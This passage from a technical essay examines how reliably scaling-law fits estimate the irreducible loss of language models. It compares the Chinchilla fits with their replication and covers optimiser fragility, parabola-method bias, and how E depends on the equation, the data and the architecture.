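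At Chinchilla's scale, the original equation implies that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. The replication's equation implies about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla and is in line with the original paper's two other methods.

The new value of E is not settled either. It rises to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.044, if the fit includes the five excluded runs out of 245. That change is more than twice the 0.03 standard error of the fit without them, which doesn't account for the decision to exclude them.

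### Evaluating both equations

The table splits each equation's predicted loss into its three terms, in nats per token, to show where the equations differ. It covers a model of ordinary size within the range of the experiments and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Term | Hoffmann and colleagues, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Replication, same model | Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla | Replication, Chinchilla |
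|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible term, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.360 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.477 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.531 | 2.530 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

For the smaller model, the two equations' predictions differ by less than 0.001, although their floors are 0.12 apart. The size penalties are nearly the same throughout, but the equation with the lower floor has a larger penalty for limited data, which offsets the difference in floors.

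At Chinchilla's scale, the data penalties have shrunk by different amounts, and the original equation predicts a loss of 1.92 (1.94 with rounded exponents), while the replication predicts 1.97. The reducible loss is 0.23 in the original and 0.16 in the replication, or 12% and 8% of the total. This difference looks small in nats but is very large when converted to compute. No measured loss can directly distinguish between the two floors, because the colour scale in the original figure stops at 2.00, above both values of E.

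The smaller model also helps explain how Kaplan and colleagues could fit the loss without a constant. In the replicated equation, that model's reducible loss is 28% of the total and falls roughly as C^−0.18 when size and data grow together. The total loss therefore falls as about C^−0.05 at that point, the same exponent they fitted to the whole loss. Curves with and without a constant separate only at higher compute, where the one with a constant flattens.

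### Why the fit is fragile

*Skaling* (2026) gives several reasons why fitting five constants to hundreds of runs is hard. A and B are in the hundreds or thousands, while the exponents are fractions. The error is nearly flat over large regions, so optimisers tend to stop early, and the other constants can easily compensate for a wrong value of E. In the paper's tests, L-BFGS needed careful tuning to find good fits reliably, while a search method that doesn't use gradients found the same fits without tuning.

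*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance on artificial data. The error curved about 350 billion times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, where A and B could change with almost no effect. Once α and β are fixed, the equation is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary regression gives the best values of those three exactly. The paper's remedy is therefore to search over only the two exponents, which reduces the ratio to 11.

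This method recovered all five constants almost perfectly on data without noise, but its advantage was smaller on noisy data. Over 9,216 fits, the worst error in the exponent a was 34%, compared with 44% for a version of the standard procedure and 296% for a cruder fit from a single random starting point.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a slower search that is mathematically guaranteed to come close to the best possible fit. They used it to check the standard procedure on four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. With 3,125 starting points, the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Part of that gap may come from the same fault as in earlier fits, since they also averaged the error over runs and kept the optimiser's default settings. They also found that fits with almost the same error can make very different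 predictions at larger scales.

Even with a perfect optimiser, the estimate of E would depend on which error the fit minimises. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs in several ways. E was 1.91 with squared errors in the loss, 1.89 with squared errors in its logarithm, and 1.83 with a Huber function. This range of 0.08 is more than twice the replication's standard error, and it comes entirely from how heavily each method penalises the runs that fit worst. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sets the Huber threshold at 5% instead of 0.1%, which in effect means using squared errors for any run that fits reasonably well.

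### Errors in the parameter counts

The model sizes used in the fit can also be wrong. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the model dimensions listed beside them. Depending on the formula, a model's count can differ by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the replication's fit with three versions of the counts, and none of the five constants changed significantly, mostly because A can absorb an error that is the same percentage for every model.

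Adding the same number to every model's parameter count distorts the fit more. An extra 40 million would almost double the count for the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 42 million parameters, but would hardly change the count for the largest. The loss then seems to fall faster with size and level off sooner, so the fitted floor, E, rises. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the added amount from about −40 million to +40 million, E rose from 1.565 to 1.897.

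They describe this as a gentle rise, which is fair if the aim is to choose a model size. But it is large for estimating the floor, at almost three times the gap between the original and replicated values of E. The ends of the range are extreme, but a milder error of this kind could easily happen. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Kaplan and colleagues left them out. Embedding parameters make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

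### The parabola method

Many laboratories avoid the five-constant fit and use Chinchilla Approach 2, also known as the IsoFLOP method. They fix the compute, train models of several sizes, plot the loss against the logarithm of size and fit a parabola. Its lowest point gives the best model size for that much compute. This method does not give a value for E, but it can be used to check an equation that does, as it was for the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

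Czech and colleagues found that the method is biased even on perfect data. Unless α and β are equal, the true curve is steeper on one side of its minimum, so the parabola's minimum is slightly off. With Chinchilla's exponents, the predicted number of training tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP was 5.1% too low when model sizes ranged from 1/16 to 16 times the best size, but only 0.3% too low when they ranged from half to double.

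In real experiments, the range of model sizes is also rarely centred on the best size, because nobody knows that size in advance. If the centre drifts as compute increases, the exponents are wrong as well, and the error grows with extrapolation. On runs that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, the parabola method gave about 60% more training tokens than the full equation. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the model size it gave would waste 37.9% of the compute compared with the full equation, or 12.5% after Czech and colleagues removed badly placed runs. Agreement with the parabola method is therefore only a rough check on a fitted equation.

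### Predicting larger runs

A stricter check is to predict the losses of larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla equation to small runs and tests it on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. The average Huber error corresponds to a prediction error of about 0.9% on the fitted runs and about 9% on the larger ones. Switching to least squares made little difference. At a loss of 2 nats per token, 9% is 0.18 nats, which is more than the reducible loss that the replicated equation gives for Chinchilla.

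Accurate predictions over a shorter distance don't establish a value for E either. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with a power law in the style of Kaplan and colleagues at 20 times the compute of the fitted runs, with the new runs simulated by a program trained on real ones. For language models, which equation was more accurate depended on how the fitted runs were chosen. A curve that falls towards zero can thus predict loss at 20 times the compute about as well as one that has a floor.

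## Why equally good fits give different floors

Even if the scaling law has exactly the right form and the optimiser works perfectly, the training runs may not determine E precisely, because curves with different floors can be almost identical over the range the runs cover.

A simplified law with one variable shows the problem. Let x be the scale of a run in units of the smallest run, so that x = 100 means a hundred times as large. Two possible laws are

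L = 1.8 + 0.6x^−0.2

L = 1.7 + 0.7x^−0.1575

Both laws give a loss of 2.40 at x = 1 and 2.04 at x = 100. In between, they differ by at most about 0.4%, or 0.009 nats. At x = 1,000,000, the first gives 1.84 and the second gives 1.78. To reach a loss of 1.84, x must be about 760,000 under the first law but about 27,000 under the second, a 28-fold difference.

Changing the second law's amplitude to 0.696 and its exponent to 0.159 roughly halves the largest gap of 0.4% while keeping the floor at 1.7.

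Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the five-constant equation to 240 of the recovered Chinchilla runs and got the same E as the earlier replication. The mean squared error of their fit corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.02 nats, more than twice the largest gap between the two laws above. Random misses of that size would average out over enough runs, but misses shared by neighbouring runs would not, and they could easily hide the difference between a floor of 1.7 and one of 1.8.

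### The trade-off between floor, exponent and amplitude

Many other floors work almost as well. Every curve in this table gives 2.40 at x = 1 and 2.04 at x = 100:

| Floor | Amplitude | Exponent | Loss at x = 10 | Loss at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 2.18 | 1.84 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.1575 | 2.19 | 1.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 2.20 | 1.69 |
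| 0 | 2.4 | 0.0354 | 2.21 | 1.47 |

The amplitude is the reducible loss at x = 1, which is the smallest run. If the floor drops by 0.1, the amplitude has to rise by 0.1 to keep the fitted loss of that run unchanged.

The exponent then has to fall to keep the slope about the same. When x grows by 1%, the reducible loss shrinks by α%, so the slope of the loss curve depends on α times the reducible loss. At x = 10, the first law has a reducible loss of 0.379 and an exponent of 0.2, giving a product of 0.076. The second has a larger reducible loss, 0.487, but a smaller exponent, giving a product of 0.077. The two curves therefore have nearly the same height and slope in the middle of the data.

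Equally good fits with different floors differ over the fitted range only in how fast they flatten. The law with the higher floor falls slightly faster at the small end of that range and slightly slower at the large end. This difference in curvature is the only evidence about the floor, and over a hundredfold range it amounts to less than 0.01 nats.

If we plot the fitting error against the three constants, the good fits lie along a narrow, curved valley. Moving along the valley changes all three constants together but hardly changes the error. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped this region for a one-variable law and found it long and curved, though they used a generous error tolerance to make the shape visible. The five-constant equation allows more ways to compensate, because changes in the model-size constants (A and α), the data constants (B and β), or both can offset a change in E.

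The valley is also asymmetric. Raising the floor from 1.8 to 1.9 changes the loss at x = 10 by 0.015 nats, while lowering it from 1.8 to zero changes the loss by only 0.034. Training runs therefore rule out floors that are too high much more effectively than floors that are too low. Apart from noise, the floor also can't be above the lowest measured loss, and there is no comparable lower limit.

Fits to real data show the same lopsidedness. *Practical Scaling Laws* fits a different equation, with eight constants, to the Chinchilla runs and gets E = 1.46, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88. The paper describes E as the hardest constant to identify, because doing so requires the most expensive runs, which combine a large model, a large dataset and long training.

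### How far good fits can disagree

The standard procedure doesn't show how much better the true minimum is than the fit it reports, or which other fits are just as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed their search to answer both questions.

The search uses branch and bound, covering all plausible values of the constants with boxes. Mlodozeniec and Frei first rewrite the equation so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. The lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest loss that any fit in the box can predict for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up these distances gives a lower bound on the error of every fit in the box.

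If that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining box could contain a noticeably better fit. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest losses that any near-best fit predicts at a larger scale. The range between them is the prediction envelope.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tried this on ten artificial runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% noise. They found two fits of the one-variable law whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. At that scale, all fits within 1% of the minimum error gave values from 0.120 to 0.239.

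Poor optimisation can't explain this gap, because the search certified that both fits were close to the minimum. But Mlodozeniec and Frei chose the data to be ambiguous. The true curve is two power laws joined together, with no floor. Its loss at 300 times the range is about 0.045, which is below the envelope. Even a certified envelope can therefore exclude the true loss if the equation is wrong.

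A fit can also produce a floor where none exists. In *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted a constant plus a power law to simulated curves of error against resources, all with a true floor of zero. The fitted floor made up between 1% and 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the curve.

For real data, Mlodozeniec and Frei used four sets of runs:

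| Set of runs | Number of runs | Smallest compute (FLOP) | Largest compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on the public DCLM dataset | 149 | 1.05 × 10¹⁸ | 3.83 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open suite from the Marin Project | 81 | 3.28 × 10¹⁸ | 3.64 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla, recovered from the figures | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Meta's Llama 3, recovered from the figures | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²² |

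They fitted the five-constant equation to each set with the standard procedure and 3,125 starting points. Then, among fits with the same error or less, they searched for the ones that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest compute. These fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

### Poor optimisation or real ambiguity

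Some of that disagreement comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits' errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum, so "no worse than the standard fit" can be an easy test to pass. More starting points usually gave a better fit and a narrower envelope, though not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

A rough calculation helps separate the two causes. With about 100 runs and independent noise, moving one constant two standard errors from its best value raises the sum of squared errors by about 4%. The standard procedure uses the Huber function instead of squares, but the comparison should hold approximately. A fit whose error is 2% above the minimum is therefore practically as good as the best one, while a fit 180% above the minimum is a bad fit.

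In one of the four sets, the standard fit came within 2% of the minimum and the disagreement was also at least 14-fold, so almost all of that disagreement must be real ambiguity. In the set where the standard fit was 180% above the minimum, a better optimiser would probably remove much of the disagreement, but nobody knows how much. Certifying envelopes for five constants at such tight tolerances would have taken more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had.

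The search for fits to the real data was an ordinary local one and may have missed more extreme fits, so the true envelopes at the same error threshold are at least as wide as those it found. The calculation also treats every measured loss as exact, although each comes from a single run. Another random seed would give slightly different losses and a different set of good fits.

### Leaving the constant out

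Dropping the constant from the fit also shows the link between floor and exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss as a power law in model size for six models from the open Pythia suite, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Without a constant, the exponent was a little more than half as large as with one, and the mean squared error was almost ten times as high.

As in Kaplan and colleagues' fits, the exponent now describes the whole loss, so it is roughly the real exponent times the reducible share of the loss. For the first law above, at x = 10, this gives 0.2 × 0.379/2.179 ≈ 0.035, which matches the exponent in the table's last row. By the same reasoning, the nearly twofold change in Pythia's exponent suggests that the constant made up roughly half of the loss.

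All six models had the same amount of training data, so that constant includes both E and the penalty for limited data, and is not an estimate of the entropy floor. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the same problem in the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues published for language, which also came from a fit without a constant.

In the example, the best curve with no floor misses by up to 0.8%, while the best one with a floor of 1.7 misses by 0.2%. So even six runs can be enough to reject a floor of zero, but choosing between 1.7 and 1.8 takes far more precise data.

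### Errors at the smallest and largest runs

Not every run has the same influence on the result. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate how an error in one measured loss affects a forecast. They treat the floor as known, which turns the fit into a straight line on logarithmic axes. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured values, and the weight of run j is

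1/K + (u* − ū)(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(uₖ − ū)²

where K is the number of runs, u is the logarithm of a run's scale, ū is the average of u, and u* is the scale of the forecast. The further a run is from the middle, the more its error matters.

With four evenly spaced runs and a forecast one step beyond the largest, the runs' weights, from smallest to largest, are −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. For a forecast six steps beyond, they are −2, −1/2, 1 and 5/2, so a 1% error in the largest run's reducible loss changes the forecast by about 2.5%.

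If the floor is unknown, the middle runs matter too, because the estimated floor depends on how much the curve bends. Suppose seven runs follow the first law, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from x = 1 to x = 100, and we fit all three constants by least squares. Adding 0.01 nats to the largest run's loss raises the fitted floor by about 0.06. The same error raises the floor by about 0.04 if it is in the smallest run, and lowers it by slightly less than 0.04 if it is in the middle run. High losses at either end make the curve look more bent, as if it were already flattening towards a higher floor.

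If all seven runs have independent errors of 0.01 nats, the standard error of E is about 0.1. That is too large to distinguish an E of 1.7 from 1.8, even though each loss is accurate to about half a percent. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

The smallest and largest runs are often the least reliable. Lourie and colleagues trained models with random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models therefore need a much longer search before their losses are usable. With 4 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Large models are easier to tune, but each run costs so much that there are usually only a few.

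Bad settings can only raise a model's loss above what it could have reached, so at either end of the range they tend to raise the fitted floor. The Chinchilla replication excluded five high-loss runs, and including them raised E, which fits this pattern.

Careful tuning doesn't solve the problem by itself. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The fitted curves agree well near the data, but the irreducible error "varies wildly across estimates". They conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the loss has begun to level off.

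How the floor is fitted can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the one that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger scales. When they fitted one floor for both, it stayed behind.

### Why good fit statistics are not enough

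A high R² is weak evidence for a fitted floor. R² is the share of the variation in loss that a curve explains, and loss differs far more between small and large runs than rival curves differ in their predictions. If the runs follow the first law, the second explains more than 99% of the variation, and the best curve with no floor explains almost 99%.

Another common check is to subtract the estimated floor from the losses and see whether the remainder is a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law should be. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this needs an extremely accurate E, especially for the largest runs, where little reducible loss is left. A wrong floor can also pass the check. Subtracting 1.7 from the first law's losses at x = 1, 10 and 100 leaves 0.70, 0.48 and 0.34, which fit a straight line with an R² of 0.999. The true floor of 1.8 gives a perfect line, but a little noise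 would hide the difference.

A small bootstrap error is better evidence, because it measures how much E changes when the mix of runs changes. But it misses errors shared by all the runs. If all the small models are poorly tuned, every resample contains the same bias, and all the refits give a similar, wrong floor. Resampling also adds no runs larger than the largest real one. The refits can also agree simply because the optimiser stopped early, as in the original Chinchilla analysis.

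Holding the floor fixed can make the error bars for the other constants misleadingly narrow. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the amplitude and the slope. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, give an example from particle physics. They fitted the five-constant equation to models that classify the sprays of particles from collisions, and any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the runs almost equally well. The best fit put the floor at practically zero and the data exponent between 0.057 and 0.063, but with a nonzero floor the exponent could be as high as about 0.09.

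Uslu and colleagues then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The law predicted all five losses to within 1%. Yet its floor of practically zero can't be right, because some collisions are impossible to classify with certainty. The largest model's loss was 0.758, so the range of plausible floors still spanned more than a quarter of that loss.

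## How the fitted floor depends on the equation, the text and the model

Most of the fits compared so far use the same equation, and nobody knows whether it is the right one for language. A small change to the equation can shift E much more than noise in the training runs does. E also depends on the training and test text, and may depend on the model's design.

### Coupling model size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues' equation adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so it implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In *Skaling* (August 2026), Videau and colleagues at Meta tested this by comparing neighbouring training runs, without assuming an equation, and found that larger models generally gain more from extra data. The additive equation was accurate for runs with a typical balance of size and data, but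 it was off by several percent for the most unbalanced runs.

Their fix adds a single exponent, k, to the reducible loss:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives back the additive equation. With k below 1, more data helps a large model more than a small one. Videau and colleagues fitted both equations to four sets of runs:

| Set of runs | k | E, additive equation | E, coupled equation |
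|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own grid: web text, code and mathematics | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Farseer, a published grid | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Farseer, code only | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Chinchilla, recovered from the figures | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.85 |

Values can be compared only within a row, because the sets use different text and possibly different units. On Meta's grid, E drops by 0.61, about five times the gap between the original Chinchilla value and the replication's.

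A small example shows why a k below 1 can lower the floor. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.2. Unlimited size alone would lower it to 1.8, and unlimited data alone would lower it to 2.0. The additive equation adds the two gains of 0.4 and 0.2, so E, the loss with unlimited size and data, would be 1.6.

Suppose the coupled equation has k = 0.5 and E = 1.2, with a size term of 0.64 and a data term of 0.36 in the brackets. The square root of their sum is 1, so the loss is again 2.2. Without the size term, the loss is 1.2 + √0.36 = 1.8. Without the data term, it is 1.2 + √0.64 = 2.0. Both equations give the same three losses, but their floors differ by 0.4.

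The fitted exponents also show the trade-off. With unlimited data, the reducible loss in the coupled equation falls as N^(−αk). On Meta's grid, αk is 0.73 × 0.31, or about 0.23, while the exponent in the additive fit is 0.34. The slower decline comes with a lower floor, as in the previous section, and the coupled fit can make this trade-off by adjusting k as well as α.

The coupled equation often predicts better than the additive one, which might be a reason to trust its floor. On three runs of about 10²² FLOP, well beyond the fitted part of Meta's grid, its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the additive equation. Its floor is also steadier on that grid. When Videau and colleagues fitted only the runs that used the least compute, the coupled E rose from 1.14 to 1.18, while the additive E rose from 1.75 to 2.16.

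But on the Farseer grid, where the floor almost vanished, the error on the seven largest runs fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Videau and colleagues got an error of 0.8% with the additive equation by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and calculating E afterwards. The best forecast for these runs therefore came from an equation with k = 1, so the forecasts don't support a floor of 0.03.

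Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor is zero either. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant. A floor near zero would also be implausible for models that read only 2,048 tokens at a time, even if the entropy rate of language were zero. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) discusses that hypothesis, which only a minority of researchers hold.

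On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the coupled equation predicts about as well as the additive one and lowers E by only 0.06, which somewhat supports the best-known estimate. That support may be weak, because Videau and colleagues warn that badly tuned learning rates and batch sizes can hide the coupling, and the Chinchilla runs used a different tuning recipe from Meta's.

### Other equations

Coupling doesn't always lower E. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six datasets. They fitted both the additive equation and a coupled one, Kaplan and colleagues' equation with a constant added. The two values of E differed by at most 0.04 on each dataset.

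The floor changed little because the overall exponents barely moved. This was so even though the outer exponent in their coupled equation was about 0.45, not far from the k on Meta's grid. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the overall exponents were 0.41 for size and 0.46 for data, compared with 0.45 for both in the additive fit, so the loss fell at nearly the same rate under both equations.

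Another option is a broken power law, in which the exponent changes at some scale. If the loss starts to fall more slowly with scale partway through the range of runs, fitting a constant and a single exponent can make the slowdown look like an approaching floor, and the estimate of E is then too high. If the change happens beyond the largest run, no fit can detect it.

Something like this seems to happen with sparse autoencoders, programs that compress and reconstruct the internal activity of a language model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the fits were substantially worse without a constant, even though a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly and so should have no error floor. The paper suggests that some of the activity has little structure and takes enormous autoencoders to capture. On random noise, the error fell with an exponent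 of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activity from a small language model. At 0.04, making the autoencoder ten times larger removes just 9% of the error, so it can easily look constant. If text contains patterns that models learn this slowly, a fitted E will include the loss from them and overstate the entropy.

### The text

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same architecture, tokenizer and context length for all six datasets, but E in their coupled fits ranged from 0.85 nats per token for StarCoder, which is computer code, to 2.17 for FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. E was 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu, which is FineWeb filtered for educational value. Filtering a dataset can thus lower E by 0.2 without any improvement in the model, because the remaining text is easier to predict.

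The test text can also come from a different distribution than the training text. Even a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would then have a loss equal to the entropy of the test text plus the KL divergence between the two distributions. E therefore depends on both the training and test datasets, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues define it for each such pair.

The fitted limit of the loss on correct answers to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, depended on the training data. It was 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb, 2.39 for models trained on Proof-Pile 2, which is mostly mathematical and scientific text, and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. The entropy of the answers can't depend on what a model was trained on. If the fits are right, at least 0.4 of the 2.48 therefore comes from the mismatch between the training data and the test,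 and some of the 2.08 may as well.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) had earlier found a similar result for classifiers. The irreducible error on a new task changed with the choice of pretraining task and the number of examples from the new task, so it could not have come only from ambiguous labels.

A constant fitted to runs that all repeat one small dataset does not estimate the entropy floor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited training to 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on computation. With standard training, more passes over the data and larger models eventually made the loss worse, and the best loss was 3.75. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, made the loss fall smoothly with model size towards a limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many such models lowered the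 limit to 3.17. All three losses are far above any plausible entropy for web text, because they reflect how much each method can learn from 200 million tokens.

Repeated data can also distort a fit, even when the small runs look normal. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from a limited pool. The smaller models followed the usual scaling curve, but the larger ones had losses increasingly far above it. A fit to the small runs alone would miss this penalty, while one that included the large runs would tend to overestimate E, because their raised losses make the curve appear to level off.

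Removing exact copies may not be enough. Kazdan and colleagues found that a document and its translation change a capable model's parameters in similar directions, but change a weaker model's parameters in unrelated directions. The same dataset therefore contains less new material for a larger model. In a sample of web documents, close matches became more common than the trend predicted once the sample passed about 10 million documents. For synthetic text, this happened at about a tenth of that size. How much this raises the loss of large models is uncertain, because the training experiments used exact copies, which are the worst case.

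Memorised passages, by contrast, lower E. If a model has memorised passages that make up 5% of the test tokens, its loss on those tokens is practically zero, and a floor of 1.80 becomes 1.71. The lower figure is reasonable as an estimate for web text as a whole, which includes predictable passages such as software licences and famous quotations, but it would be too low for newly written text.

### The model

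Entropy falls with context length, so a model with a shorter context has a higher floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for models limited to 512 bytes of context. Their main estimate is equivalent to 0.46, although context may not be the only difference between the two estimates. The lowest loss any model had achieved with 512 bytes was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. The studies in this section also used different context lengths, which must explain some of the variation in E between them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' models used 512 tokens, those on Meta's grid 2,048 and Kim and colleagues' 4,096.

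Even after conversion to bits per byte, E could depend on the tokenizer, because the tokenizer might make some patterns harder to learn. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for such effects in more than 6,000 saved models. They plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another, using bits per byte to compare tokenizers. Changing the training data shifted the curves substantially, and removing duplicates from the Pile shifted them slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually made only a minor difference, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text quite differently.

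This suggests that different architectures learn similar things from the same data, but it is only indirect evidence about the floor, because two architectures can lie on the same curve and stop at different points along it.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the link between architecture and floor more directly. Transformers struggle with some tasks that require tracking a changing state. Recurrent layers, which update a running summary as they process the input, can solve such tasks. In one artificial test with 128 updates, a transformer was right 23% of the time, while a hybrid model that combined recurrent and attention layers scored 100%.

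To connect this to loss, Merrill and colleagues adapted a simple theory in which language consists of many separate tasks, some common and most rare. Predicting each token requires exactly one task. Before a model learns a task, its loss on the corresponding tokens is L₀. Learning the task lowers that loss by Δ if the architecture can express the task properly, and by a possibly smaller amount Δ′ if it can't. If a share ε of tasks is inexpressible, the floor is

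E = L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′

Suppose L₀ is 4 nats, Δ is 2.4 and Δ′ is 1.4. The floor is then 1.6 nats for an architecture that can express every task, and 1.7 nats for one that can express only 90% of them, however large it gets.

The result depends on Δ′ being smaller than Δ. A model might instead approximate an inexpressible task with a huge lookup table. It would then need more parameters or data to do just as well, but its floor would be the same.

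Merrill and colleagues trained three architectures at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the average loss on 11 collections of text. They fitted the additive equation twice, once with all five constants free and once with both exponents fixed at 0.22. These are the values of E, with 95% intervals:

| Architecture | All constants free | Exponents fixed at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
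| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) |
| Recurrent layers only | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) | 1.61 (1.59 to 1.62) |

In the free fit, the transformer has the highest floor and the purely recurrent model has the lowest. Fixing the exponents reverses the order. Merrill and colleagues think the hybrid's apparent advantage in the first column is an artefact of the fit, and they find no clear evidence that architecture affects the floor.

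In the second column, the intervals for the transformer and the purely recurrent model don't overlap, but this isn't good evidence of a real difference. The intervals are narrow because the fit fixes the exponent at 0.22 for every architecture. If the true exponents differ slightly, the resulting error shifts the fitted value of E.

The hybrid did learn more from the same amount of data, which fits the version of the theory in which expressivity leaves the floor unchanged. That support is mixed, because a probably less expressive version of the recurrent layers scaled about equally well. The free intervals are up to 0.76 nats wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 nats like the one in the example.

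### Whether E is the entropy of text

A LessWrong reader objected to Barnett's 2023 method because E is only the limit of one architecture and training regime on one dataset. Barnett agreed with this description but thought E should still equal the entropy if the models can represent a rich enough set of functions. The entropy can be defined as the limit that ever more capable predictors approach, which is much like extrapolating a scaling law to infinite size. Barnett conceded that real models might not reach this limit, for instance because of their limited context.

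The objection is strongest where the training and test text differ, as the HellaSwag results show. But Barnett meant the entropy of whatever distribution the models are learning, so a change of dataset should change E on either view. The two sides disagree about whether E also depends on architecture and training. The intervals in the Olmo Hybrid study are too wide to settle the question for architecture. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* gives Barnett's view a little support. It found that loss first falls with context at the same rate across architectures, so at least that part of the curve seems to be a property of the text.

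Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on training. With 200 million tokens, their three recipes had limits between 3.17 and 3.75. When they repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited data, all three limits fell between 1.89 and 1.96. They point out that the limits would all equal the entropy of the text if every recipe made the best possible predictions given infinite data and compute. Barnett makes nearly the same assumption.

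The agreement is encouraging, but each extrapolation uses only four dataset sizes, and for two of the recipes the four points are themselves extrapolated limits. All three recipes also train the same kind of transformer with the same context length, so anything this design can't learn would raise all three limits.

Some researchers treat E as the entropy without testing these assumptions. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates an irreducible loss of 2.677 for the house cat genome and takes it as a sign of high intrinsic entropy, with little structure to learn. That may well be true, but a model that couldn't find the structure would give the same result. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) also equates the constant with the entropy of language, but adds that separating entropy from excess loss requires human judgement.

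Barnett's argument also depends on the fitted equation holding at infinite scale, and of its assumptions this one has the weakest evidence. On Meta's grid, adding one exponent to the equation lowered the fitted E by 0.61 with the same models, text and training. A richer class of models would not settle which value is right.

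## Narrowing the estimate and reporting it as a range

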